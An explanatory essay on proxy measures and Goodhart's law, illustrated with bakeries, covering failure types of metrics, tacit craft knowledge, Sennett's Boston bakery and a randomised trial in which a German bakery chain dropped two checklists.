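# Proxy measures and skilled work: what metrics leave out, and what happens when they are optimised

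## What is a proxy measure, and why do organisations rely on one?

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record and act on in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores to stand for learning, governments use gross domestic product to stand for welfare, and universities use citation counts to stand for good research. Problems tend to start when someone attaches a bonus, a ranking or a threat of dismissal to the number. The number can then rise while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Economists and social scientists have studied this pattern for decades, usually under the name of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Machine learning researchers now study it too, because they train AI systems to raise a numerical score.

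The owner of an imaginary bakery wants good bread, loyal customers and apprentices who can one day run the ovens without her, but she records only loaves per hour and kilograms of waste. Her *true goal* is everything she cares about, whether or not she could state or measure it. She tells the staff to bake 120 loaves an hour and throw away less than five kilograms a day. That explicit instruction is the *specification*, and the two quantities in it are *proxies*. The flavour of the rye and the progress of the apprentices are *unmeasured attributes*, which matter to the true goal but are not captured by either proxy. Much of what her best baker does by feel is also unmeasured. It draws on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words.

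In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth represents the true goal as a function of a set of features of the world, and a *subset proxy* as a function of only some of them. Loaves and waste together form a subset proxy, because the owner does want bread baked and flour saved, but the two counts leave out everything else she wants. A *correlated proxy* is a quantity that nobody values for itself but that has tended to move with something they do value, as stamps on loyalty cards might move with loyalty. The same number can be used as both. The owner wants less waste for its own sake, so waste belongs in a subset proxy for the bakery's success, but if she reads falling waste as a sign that the apprentices are learning, she is using it as a correlated proxy for training. Neth also mentions a score that covers everything that matters but weights it wrongly. An example would be a scorecard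 that adds up marks for flavour, speed and teaching because nobody knows how much each is worth relative to the others.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a person, firm or algorithm pushes to raise the proxy. A tally on a whiteboard creates hardly any. A weekly bonus creates more, and a computer that reassigns bakers every ten minutes to whatever raises the tally creates even more.

The phrase "true goal" makes the owner's wishes sound more settled than they may be. If she has a business partner who would rather sell the business in two years than train anybody, the two of them have no single goal for a metric to track. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, counts this lack of a shared goal among the main causes of failure. A metric that hides a disagreement about aims may be incoherent from the start. He gives the example of education, where the aims of fitness for the job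 market, curiosity and informed citizenship can conflict.

### Why organisations count something else

Measuring the true goal takes time and money. The owner would have to taste every batch and question her customers to learn whether the bread is good, and wait three years to learn whether the apprentices are any good. The oven counter gives her a figure by noon. Manheim lists the properties that make a metric usable, including low cost, data that already exist and feedback that arrives quickly enough to act on. People often choose a metric because it is convenient in these ways. His example is the h-index, a score for scientists based on how often others cite their papers. The physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended it as "easily computable" from an existing database, and Manheim thinks the availability of the data largely determined the choice.

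Managers need proxy measures more when they are far from the work. The owner of a single bakery can smell whether the dough has soured, but someone who owns forty relies on a spreadsheet. Finance ministries also rely on numbers. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska describe how governments use them to manage public spending at every level, from national totals down to local authorities and satellite agencies.

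Comparisons also have to look fair. Two bakers who want the same promotion will accept a count more readily than the owner's impression of who is more skilled. Manheim notes that an unfair metric can erode trust even when it serves its narrow purpose. The law also sometimes requires transparency. If a baker who loses her job for slowness challenges the decision, a log of loaves per hour gives a tribunal a record to examine, which the owner's impression does not. A scheduling program, unlike the owner, can compare only quantities, so someone must supply one. Neth writes that AI designers similarly tell a system to maximise a proxy because they cannot write down the true goal.

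These are respectable reasons for relying on a proxy. Manheim criticises metrics but credits them with improvements in business, medicine and education, and Neth grants that a proxy lets people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure.

### Where the idea comes from

Complaints about counting are older than any of the laws. Hood and Piotrowska point to studies of Soviet planning from the 1950s and to a famous, though perhaps apocryphal, cartoon of the same decade in the magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. V. F. Ridgway's "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1956, made the argument stated in its title. Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975) focused on rewards, arguing that an organisation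 that rewards one kind of behaviour should expect to get it, even if it hoped for another.

The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and his claim was narrower than the one people now quote. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply in the hope of controlling inflation. Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of the money supply) whose relationship with national income had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the turmoil in property explained some of that, but the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to the law, Goodhart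 remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and claimed no deeper analysis.

Banking shows the mechanism clearly. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so a limit on one kind of money moves business into another. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart adds that the authorities may let a manipulation pass because, having announced a target, they want to report success. He was not arguing against targets in general, and *goodhart as epistemologist* sensibly notes that someone in his job at a central bank hardly could have.

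Campbell's law, usually cited to the American social scientist Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, is broader. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the more weight a number carries in social decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. If that version already contained the warning, he preceded Goodhart. Manheim also believes Campbell came first, but Ridgway was earlier than both.

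Goodhart did not write the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Strathern (1997) followed him with "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about audit in British universities. She used the example of the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. Goodhart's own entry credits her with the wording, but the confusion persists. Neth, for example, gives her sentence as Goodhart's law and cites the 1975 papers by Goodhart and Kerr.

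### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by cause. They imagine a regulator (here, the bakery's owner) who does not fully know the true goal *G* and so acts on a metric *M*, for instance by keeping only options that score above some threshold.

In a *regressional* failure, the measure equals the goal plus random error (*M* = *G* + noise), so choosing the highest *M* selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose the owner promotes the baker who made the most loaves last week. She is probably good, but she probably also had a reliable oven and a run of simple orders, so her count next week will probably be lower. This problem affects every inexact measure. It may also explain some of what Goodhart saw, since each central bank had chosen the monetary aggregate with the best record, which would have been partly due to luck.

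*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes the system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Between 80 and 120 loaves an hour, the bakery's faster shifts may also be better organised and make better bread. At 200 loaves an hour, bakers can keep up only by cutting short the dough's rise, so the faster shifts now make bad bread. The owner's rule may always have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the process may change at some threshold, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

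A *causal* failure comes from the owner's own intervention. In the past, good demand forecasts had kept waste low and the shelves full for regular customers. The owner notices that low waste and contented customers go together, so she orders smaller batches to cut waste. Waste falls, but the shelves are empty by eleven. The old correlation was real and nobody has cheated, but the correlation came from good forecasting, which ordering smaller batches does not improve.

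*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with different aims. If the owner offers a bonus for low waste, some stale loaves will be recorded as staff meals or samples. Hood and Piotrowska call this creative categorisation, and they readily found it in British public finance, where officials had reason to place spending under whichever heading ministers favoured. They class it as gaming, which they define as behaviour that may defeat the purpose of a rule without being clearly illegal. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate adversarial failure with a story they caution may not be true, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

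One bonus scheme can produce all four at once. Identifying which are present still helps, because the remedies differ. Averaging the loaf count over three months, for example, will remove much of the luck but won't stop a baker from hiding stale bread.

### Incomplete is not the same as harmful

Discussions of metrics often conflate the claim that a proxy is incomplete with the claim that using it does harm. The first is nearly always true, and true by definition for a subset proxy, but the second depends on conditions. The famous formulations differ on whether harm follows. Goodhart wrote about a statistical relationship that stops holding, and Strathern about a measure that stops being a good one, neither of which implies that the work itself gets worse. Campbell did expect the social process itself to suffer.

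Neth uses the term *proxy failure* for the harmful case, in which raising the proxy eventually lowers the true goal, and works through a small model in which the result depends on the starting point. For a bakery, let *x* be the output of bread, *y* the training of apprentices, and *x* + *y* the true goal. Limited hours impose the constraint 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best balance is *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An owner who maximises bread alone ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. Training falls to its minimum in such models generally, not just with these numbers. The owner ends up much worse off if she started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better off if she started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, even though nobody trains the apprentices any more. From (2, 2), she could have done better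 still by stopping when output reached 4 and leaving training at 2, which uses all the hours and gives a total of 6.

Sometimes the proxy and the true goal do not conflict. In another of Neth's examples, a fixed total of 5 is divided between two quantities, and the measured one matters twice as much as the other. Putting everything into the measured quantity then maximises both the proxy and the true goal, even though the proxy still leaves out the other quantity.

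Regressional error is unavoidable, but it is mild when it is the only error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, options that score above the threshold are still better on average than the rest, though by less than their scores suggest. The owner who promotes on last week's loaf count will overestimate her new head baker, but she will still have done better than if she had chosen at random.

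## What do skilled workers know and care about that a measure leaves out?

Suppose a bakery owner employs a technician to look after the ovens and records how many repairs he finishes. A repair that lasts five years appears in her log once. If he instead patches the same oven badly every month, the log lists sixty repairs over those five years, and he looks busy. She cares whether repairs last, but the log doesn't record that. She could add it by recording return visits, although she would have to wait for the answer.

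Other gaps are harder to close. The bakery owner's best baker can press a piece of dough and tell that it needs two more minutes, but cannot write instructions that would let a newcomer do the same. The owner can count what this knowledge produces, such as good loaves and less waste, without having the knowledge written down. If the baker leaves, she may not notice that the bakery has lost it.

The baker also takes pride in a sound loaf and likes teaching apprentices. Both belong to the craft, but it is less obvious that a measure should include them, because they are not part of the true goal for an owner who cares only about profit.

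### One bakery, visited twice

In *The Corrosion of Character*, the sociologist Richard Sennett (1998) describes a Boston bakery that he visited twice, about twenty-five years apart. On his first visit, most of the bakers were Greek Americans whose fathers had worked for the same firm. The work took years to learn. The men constantly had their hands in flour and water, and they judged by smell and sight when the bread was ready. They were proud of their skill but told Sennett that they did not enjoy the job. The ovens often burned them, the primitive dough mixer took a lot of strength to operate, and the heat frequently made them vomit. Because they worked at night, they hardly saw their families during the week.

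By the second visit a giant food company owned the bakery and had computerised it. The staff could make a thousand French loaves one day and a thousand bagels the next. The rooms were cool and quiet. Workers no longer touched the ingredients or the bread, and few of them saw the loaves. They followed the baking on a screen, where icons showed things like the colour of the bread.

Those icons were themselves a proxy. The computer derived their colour from the oven's temperature and the baking time, so it sometimes differed from the colour of the actual crust. The system's estimate of the yeast's strength was sometimes wrong too. Workers could correct a little of this by adjusting settings, but they could not repair the machines, which broke down fairly often, or make bread by hand in the meantime. It was simplest to throw the spoiled loaves away, reprogram the computer and start again. The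 old bakery had wasted very little, but now burnt bread filled large plastic bins every day. Sennett concluded that the workers no longer knew how to make bread, and Eugene McCarraher's (1999) review of the book in the magazine *Commonweal* quotes one of them as saying "I'm not really a baker".

The men from the first visit had all retired, and the company had replaced them with people who never learned the trade. The foreman, whom the book calls Rodney Everts, had risen from apprentice to master baker. He ran voluntary classes in breadmaking, but only two workers came. One who stayed away said he was not going to do this job for the rest of his life. Most of the people Everts hired left within two years. He welcomed the new machines and blamed the turnover on low pay. He also wanted everyone in the building at the same time so that they could deal with problems together. The technology,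 the ownership, the hours and the union's strength had all changed between the two visits, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from automation.

The company's choices also may not have failed by its own standards. Sennett, a keen amateur cook, found the bread that wasn't thrown away excellent, and the bakery was popular and profitable. The managers presumably knew about the bins and may have calculated that burnt bread cost less than skilled wages. Sennett gives no figures for waste or wages that would settle the matter.

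This account comes from one observer at one site, and he explains in his preface that he disguised people heavily, changed places and times, and sometimes merged several voices into one or split one into several. It is good evidence that a firm can go on selling excellent bread after nearly everyone in it has lost the ability to make any, but we can infer little from it about how often that happens. The comparison also depends on its starting point. McCarraher, who admired the interviews, objected that the postwar decades were a historical anomaly and a misleading standard for later capitalism. An extract from the book *Good Bread Is Back*, printed in Bakers Journal, describes an eighteenth-century Paris bakery where assistants slept on the premises, breathed flour dust and dripped sweat into the dough. The cool, quiet bakery looks much better compared with that one.

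### Why a baker cannot write it all down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the usual explanation of why skilled people cannot fully describe what they do. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote. Tsoukas (2002) sets out his argument in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* Someone driving a nail attends to the nail, and uses the feeling of the hammer in her palm to guide her next stroke without attending to that feeling. Polanyi called her awareness of the nail *focal* and her awareness of the handle *subsidiary*, and held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. If she concentrates on her grip, she hits the nail badly. A baker kneading dough likewise relies on warmth, pressure and stickiness that she would struggle to list.

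Knowing the rule would not necessarily help her. Polanyi's example is cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip steers into the fall, and riding in a curve keeps her upright. For a given angle of lean, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed:

curvature = *g* tan *θ* / *v*<sup>2</sup>

Here *θ* is the lean, *v* the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of five degrees, the right curve has a radius of about 29 metres at five metres per second and about 117 metres at twice that speed. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and a learner who did would still fall off, because she would have to apply it and make many other adjustments faster than she can think.

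People acquire such knowledge by practising beside someone who has it. Polanyi describes a medical student who looks at a chest X-ray and sees the shadows of the heart and ribs with a few blotches between them, while the experts discuss things he cannot find in the picture. If he perseveres, he gradually stops noticing the ribs and begins to see scars and signs of disease. By then he uses his knowledge of radiology much as the carpenter uses the hammer.

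Scholars disagree about whether the obstacle to writing this knowledge down is practical or absolute. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the physics of cycling can be fully explained in principle, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use it on the road. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), a preprint, rejects that view and argues that the variables in skilled action affect one another continuously, which makes the knowledge impossible to write down at any length. The cycling formula counts somewhat against the preprint's claim, since it links lean, speed and curvature in a single line. But it covers only three variables, and a baker has to deal with at least flour, water, yeast, temperature and time.

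Written instructions can convey some of the knowledge if the reader already has the right experience. In a sixteenth-century French craft manuscript, the writer tells people making stucco to "knead it as if you wanted to make bread". Le Pouesard (2020) explains in *Bread as Mediating Material* that he was relying on his readers' memory of how dough feels.

Instruments can also come close to a baker's touch. Bakers traditionally stretch a piece of dough into a thin film to judge whether they have mixed it enough. According to *Dough Mixing Supervision*, a trade overview, the power a mixer draws usually peaks just after the point an expert would choose, so a power meter is a good proxy if someone corrects for the delay. In *Basic knowledge models for the design of bread texture*, della Valle, Chiron and colleagues worked with specialists to define explicit variables for mixing, proofing, laminating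 and baking. Both efforts depended on people who could already judge dough, and nobody can calibrate the meter without an expert to identify when the dough is ready.

Workers instruct and correct one another all the time, so calling a skill "tacit" can make it sound more mysterious than it is. *The Trouble with 'Tacit Knowledge'*, an article about cooperative work, argues that the contrast between tacit and explicit knowledge is a poor framework for studying how workers do this. Tsoukas also thinks that people can discuss their skills usefully by drawing one another's attention to things. For example, a baker who cannot define good dough can still put an apprentice's hand in the bowl and explain that the dough should be wetter.

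### Did a bread machine capture a baker's knowledge?

In 1987 the Japanese company Matsushita launched the Home Bakery, Japan's first fully automatic bread machine for home use. The first prototype had not made good enough bread, and the designers had to make it knead properly. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe how the designers did this in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), in a passage that Tsoukas quotes at length.

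Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. At first her bread came out different from his, although they used the same ingredients. She learned by watching, copying and failing, and neither she nor the baker could explain systematically what he did. Her colleagues remained puzzled, so the company sent engineers to the hotel to knead dough too. Tanaka eventually described the movement as a "twisting stretch" and asked for the machine's propeller to turn faster or more strongly. The engineers added ribs inside the case, which held the dough back so it stretched as the propeller turned. After a year of trial and error, by this account, the machine reproduced the baker's technique and the quality of the bread Tanaka had learned to make.

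Nonaka and Takeuchi used the episode as an example of converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas replies that this misreads Polanyi. Tanaka learned a technique that engineers could imitate, but she also learned a way of making bread that she could show only by doing it. The phrase "twisting stretch" is a hint, and it probably helped the engineers because they had kneaded dough themselves.

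For *The bread-making machine* (2007), Collins and Ribeiro made bread with and without a machine and analysed the actions involved before and after mechanisation. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. Its success otherwise depends on what other people contribute, and a master baker does not need their help. They call the machine a "social prosthesis", which works because people have rearranged the world around it.

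Their argument relies on Collins's distinction between two types of action. A person or machine can perform a *mimeomorphic* action by copying the visible movements. In a *polimorphic* action, the right movements change with the social setting, so the person has to understand that setting. DevelopSense, a site about software testing, illustrates this with driving. Most North American drivers let the car change gear, but merging into traffic depends on how drivers in a particular country treat one another. Driverless taxis have since weakened that example, but the distinction still helps explain what a bread machine leaves to people. The machine kneads the dough, while someone still has to buy suitable flour, keep the yeast fresh and decide whether the household prefers a soft crust.

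This dispute matters to an employer deciding which of her staff still need to know how to bake, though it hardly matters to a household, which gets its bread either way. If the machine contains the master baker's knowledge, the employer can let him go, but if people are making up for what the machine can't do, she needs someone present who is able to do that. The Boston company had arranged its work so that hardly anyone there could step in when the yeast behaved oddly.

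### Knowledge that works in one place

James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, used the Greek word *metis* for the practical intelligence that people develop by dealing with a particular, changing environment. Some of it is easy to state. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he repeats the story that Squanto, a Native American, advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a fixed date in an almanac, this rule accounts for a late spring. A baker may similarly know that the oven by the door runs cool in January. Head office cannot put this in a manual for forty bakeries, because it applies to only one of them.

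Scott's best-known example of what planners can destroy is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, officials who wanted a predictable timber yield replaced mixed woodland with even rows of conifers, mostly spruce, and cleared the undergrowth. Timber was a subset proxy for the value of the forest. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants almost at once. The first generation of spruce grew well because the old forest had enriched the soil. Later generations grew less well, and the damage took about a century to show clearly in the timber.

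He also discusses strikes in which employees nearly halt work by following every written rule exactly, as Paris taxi drivers have done with the traffic code. The tactic works because normal service depends on judgement that the rules omit, much as the bread machine depends on its owner.

Scott chose cases in which planners failed, so we cannot tell from his book how often they do. He also did not think that all old know-how deserves protection. He observes that scrubbing clothes on a river stone is a skill, and that people gladly give it up when they can afford a washing machine.

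### Goods that only the craft can give

The knowledge that a measure leaves out can matter because it helps bakers make bread, but their pride in a loaf may matter even if it doesn't make the loaf any better. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an influential account of such goods in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines someone paying a child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. If he cheats then, he only deprives himself of those goods.

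Sweets, money and status are *external* goods. The child could get them in other ways, and what one person wins is no longer available to others. *Internal* goods come only from chess or something very like it, and only people with experience of the activity can properly judge them. One player's advance can enrich the game for everyone who plays.

MacIntyre applies this to what he calls practices, meaning complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. He excludes isolated skills such as bricklaying but includes architecture. Tipping dough into tins would presumably not count as a practice, while breadmaking as a whole probably would. One of the workers in Boston made nearly the same distinction when he told Sennett that he really did bake bread at home, but at the bakery he pressed buttons.

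The owner could try to measure internal goods by asking master bakers to score her apprentices' loaves, which would tell her more than counting them. But once a bonus depends on the score, an apprentice has the same motive as the child who wants sweets, and some workers come to adopt a metric as their own aim. MacIntyre did not think a practice could escape this tension by avoiding institutions, because practices need institutions to survive and institutions need money.

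An owner may benefit from internal goods even if she does not value them. A proud baker checks the bottom of a loaf when nobody is looking, and the owner does not pay extra for the inspection. This is plausible, but MacIntyre offers only concepts and examples and does not estimate how much care pride produces. The Greek bakers show that pride can coexist with a miserable job. If an owner ends the bakers' pride but the bread and the profits hold up, the bakers have lost something, but this is not a proxy failure in the strict sense, because the true goal is the owner's.

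### When measurement beats craft judgement

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, believed that employers trusted craft judgement far too much. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he argued that workers picked up their trades by word of mouth and did the same job in dozens of different ways, when observation and timing could identify the best one. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge, tabulate it and turn it into rules, which he assumed would improve on the workers' own habits. A German bakery chain later had reason to question that assumption when it removed two of its checklists. Taylor also accused workers of deliberately going slowly and hiding how fast a job could be done, though he conceded that they had a motive, since employers tended to cut the piece rate when output rose.

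His strongest example is metal cutting. A machinist has to choose how fast to run the machine and how quickly to feed the tool into the work. Taylor and his colleagues experimented for about twenty-six years and identified twelve variables that affect the answer, including the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. They then made slide rules that solved the problem in under a minute. In a shop that had built the same products for more than ten years, Taylor reported, a machine run by slide rule worked between two and a half and nine times as fast as before. The machinists were experienced but had no way to compare thousands of combinations. The result also poses a problem for the argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, because the twelve variables interact and the engineers still wrote down a usable rule.

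Taylor sometimes measured accuracy as well as speed. In a factory that made steel balls for bicycle bearings, his team wanted the women who inspected the balls to work faster. Before it rewarded output, the team set up checks on accuracy, including batches that contained a known number of defects but looked ordinary to the inspectors. Taylor reports that thirty-five women eventually did the work of 120, in a shorter day and with two-thirds greater accuracy. But the team had selected inspectors for quick reactions, and he admits that this meant dismissing many of the most intelligent, hard-working and trustworthy women.

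These figures are Taylor's own, and he was not always reliable. In 1974 the historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared his famous story about loading pig iron with other records and found that he had embellished it heavily. Still, the examples show why a long tradition in a trade is weak evidence that its methods are good. If every machinist runs the lathe too slowly, an apprentice learns to do the same from a respected master.

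Craft standards can also protect people already in the trade from outsiders. In the Greek period of the Boston bakery, jobs passed from father to son through a union local, some of whose officials faced prison for corruption. Everts, a black man born in Jamaica, got in because racial-equality rules forced the old management to take him, and the Greek bakers treated him coldly. By the second visit, Everts was in charge of a workforce that included women and Vietnamese immigrants. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that long apprenticeships were unnecessary, and that without them tradesmen would lose but the public would get cheaper goods.

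Customers may well agree with Smith. Someone who prefers a cheap, soft loaf to an expensive one with a fine crust is not making a mistake, and a master baker's disapproval is no reason for her to change her mind. Bakers' standards have also changed over time. *Dough Mixing Supervision* says that before the twentieth century people ate very dense bread made from firm dough. But the company can't learn from a customer's choice of loaf whether its apprentices are improving, or whether anyone on the staff could bake for a week if the machines stopped. The argument from cheap bread is therefore stronger against the bakers' taste than against their know-how.

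## What happened when a bakery chain removed two of its checklists?

A German bakery chain directly tested what happens when an owner measures less. Sennett's two visits to the Boston bakery can't show this because too much changed between them. Researchers picked about half of the German chain's 145 stores at random, and in April 2021 the chain dropped two of its checklists in those stores and kept them in the rest. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that sales over the next ten months were 2.7% higher in the stores without the lists. It also reports that fewer of those stores' managers quit.

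### What the staff had to write down

A central plant makes the chain's unbaked bread. In each store about ten employees bake it, make sandwiches, clean and serve customers. This is mostly shop work, so we can learn little from the trial about the kind of craft that the Greek bakers in Boston had. The staff earn slightly more than the minimum wage, and bonuses make up less than 2% of their pay.

The stores had 22 checklists. Staff used them to record, for example, when bread came out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. In a 2018 survey, employees complained of excessive control, and the head of human resources was worried that trained staff were leaving. Nobody had a complete inventory of the lists, and the sales director forgot one when he presented them to the project team.

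To find out which lists were worth keeping, research assistants interviewed 21 store managers and 18 workers. The head of the works council, the elected body that represents employees in a German firm, drove the assistants to the stores and vouched for them. Nobody refused to take part. The interviewees rated how much each list helped the company reach its goals and avoid mistakes, and estimated how long it took. Workers estimated that the lists took more than five hours a week in total, and managers estimated more than eight, though they may have exaggerated.

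Five lists took workers a lot of time and scored badly. Three concerned baking, including one that required stores to send five rolls from every batch to headquarters for testing, and the firm considered these untouchable. That left the operational checklist and the daily protocol as candidates for removal.

The *operational checklist* was a list of reminders about how to do the job, and staff had to sign every item every day. The December 2020 version included an instruction to hold a Berliner doughnut by its sides, because tongs on the top scrape off the sugar. Other versions covered eye contact and smiling. Staff spent about half an hour a week on the checklist, and many found it somewhat insulting. A weekly newsletter already contained similar information.

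Staff used the *daily protocol* to record the cash in each register, the products that had sold out, any IT problems and whatever the next shift needed to know. It took workers 38 minutes a week and store managers 52.

A signature next to "smiled" is a weak proxy for friendly service, since an employee can sign without smiling. Headquarters seldom looked at the completed forms, but it could dismiss someone for leaving them blank or filling them in falsely. The researchers did not measure how many signatures were false, so we can't tell from the trial whether staff gamed the lists.

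### What changed in the stores

The chief operating officer announced the change in a message to the selected stores. He wrote that the firm trusted staff to keep following its rules, that they would have more freedom to organise themselves, and that they could use the saved time to train new colleagues and talk to customers. Their tasks stayed the same. Mystery shoppers, who visit each store undercover about once a month, continued to score the stores.

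The estimated 2.7% increase in sales is noisy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 5.6%, and the p-value is 0.07, which means that if removing the lists had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Correcting for the two main outcomes tested, sales and the departure of trained staff, raises the p-value to 0.15. The estimated 2.3% increase in the number of customers is also compatible with no change.

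Neither of the firm's other checks showed the decline in service that some executives had expected without the checklists. Shrinkage, a combined measure of wasted and stolen food, stayed level, and mystery-shopper scores didn't fall. The data rule out a rise in shrinkage of more than about 3% and a drop in scores of more than 0.13 standard deviations. Without these two measures, the chain would not have known whether service was getting worse.

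Rare disasters are harder to rule out. A research assistant read every one-star Google review, looking for episodes such as food poisoning, and found no effect. But about 8% of the ratings in the comparison stores had one star, and the data rule out only an increase of more than 2.7 percentage points, so one-star reviews could have become a third more common undetected.

Staff turnover did not change overall, but it moved in opposite directions for trained and untrained workers. Among trained workers, who have usually completed a three-year apprenticeship, monthly departures fell by 0.44 percentage points from a base of 1.25%, or about a third. Among untrained workers, they rose by 0.64 points from a base of 2.8%, or about a fifth. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups is (p = 0.02). Store managers accounted for most of the fall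 among trained workers. Ten managers quit in the stores that kept the checklists and four in the stores that dropped them.

A plausible explanation is that being told how to hold a doughnut helps a newcomer but annoys someone who has managed a store for fifteen years. If so, an average across the whole firm would hide both effects.

Resentment in the comparison stores could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. About three-quarters of their managers had heard that other stores no longer had to fill in the lists. Those who knew rated their annoyance at only about 2.5 out of 10, and the estimate for sales barely changed when the researchers left out the stores with the most annoyed managers.

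### What the regional managers predicted

Fifteen regional managers each oversee about ten of the stores. In March 2021, before the managers knew which stores would drop the lists, a researcher phoned them and asked how well each store would run with fewer checklists. They clearly expected about half of the stores to do well. One manager didn't expect any of their stores to do well, while two expected success in at least 80% of theirs.

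Friebel and colleagues use a simple model to show why stores might differ. Let *p* be the probability that a store has a problem that would go unsolved without a checklist, *k* the cost of the problem, and *m* the probability that the checklist catches and solves it. The checklist also costs *c* in working time and *θ* in indirect harm, such as resentment at being mistrusted. The gain from removing it is then

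*c* + *θ* − *mpk*

Suppose a problem that costs €200 arises on one day in ten, and the checklist catches half of these problems. The checklist then saves an average of €10 a day. If it also takes up €4 of working time and causes €8 of indirect harm each day, the store gains €2 a day by dropping it. In a chaotic store where the problem arises on three days in ten, the checklist saves €30 a day, and dropping it loses the store €18 a day.

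The regional managers reasoned in much the same way. Of their comments explaining why they expected success, 71% mentioned an ability to avoid problems, often because the team communicated well, and 37% mentioned that staff would be happier. One manager said that a store's team would be glad to see the operational list go and that problems were unlikely. Another warned that a store would "sink into chaos" without structure.

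Their predictions were informative. The table gives the estimated effects of removing the lists, with standard errors in brackets. Each true effect probably lies within two standard errors of its estimate.

| Outcome | All stores | Success predicted | Success not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +2.7% (1.5) | +5.2% (2.0) | −0.3% (2.0) |
| Customers | +2.3% (1.5) | +4.8% (1.9) | −0.6% (2.0) |
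| Shrinkage | +0.2% (1.6) | −2.4% (2.1) | +2.4% (2.0) |
| Trained staff leaving, points per month | −0.44 (0.25) | −1.05 (0.36) | +0.08 (0.37) |
| Untrained staff leaving, points per month | +0.64 (0.39) | +0.25 (0.52) | +0.98 (0.57) |

Sales rose by about 5% in stores where the regional managers had expected success and did not change measurably elsewhere. The difference between the two groups of stores has a two-sided p-value of 0.05. The researchers named this comparison in a public registry eight days after the trial began, too early for the results to have influenced it much. This matters because searching through subgroups after a trial often turns up patterns by luck.

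The lack of a measurable change does not rule out harm. In the stores where nobody had predicted success, the interval for sales runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 4%. When the researchers also adjusted for the 46 groups within which they had randomised the stores, they found significant increases in shrinkage and staff departures in these stores. They give this analysis less weight because 46 groups is a lot for 145 stores, but the results fit the regional managers' warnings.

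The chain's records could hardly have replaced the regional managers' predictions, because sales, staff numbers, tenure, shrinkage and mystery-shopper scores together explained only about 14% of the variation in them. The rest of the variation presumably came from what the managers learned by visiting the stores and knowing the people in them, which resembles the local knowledge Scott called metis. Managers who had held the job since before 2019 predicted the effects on sales better than newer ones, but with fifteen managers this is weak evidence.

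The regional managers could also have made their predictions come true, since they knew during the trial which stores had dropped the lists. But store managers reported no difference in how often or how long the regional managers visited, even where the regional managers had expected success. Regional managers could have encouraged stores in ways that a count of visits would miss, but they seem to have had little reason to, because the researchers offered no reward for accurate predictions.

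### Trust or saved time?

Workers estimated that dropping the two lists freed a little over an hour a week for each of them. Friebel and colleagues think sales rose because staff felt trusted and so worked better. They doubt that the increase came from workers spending the freed hour serving customers.

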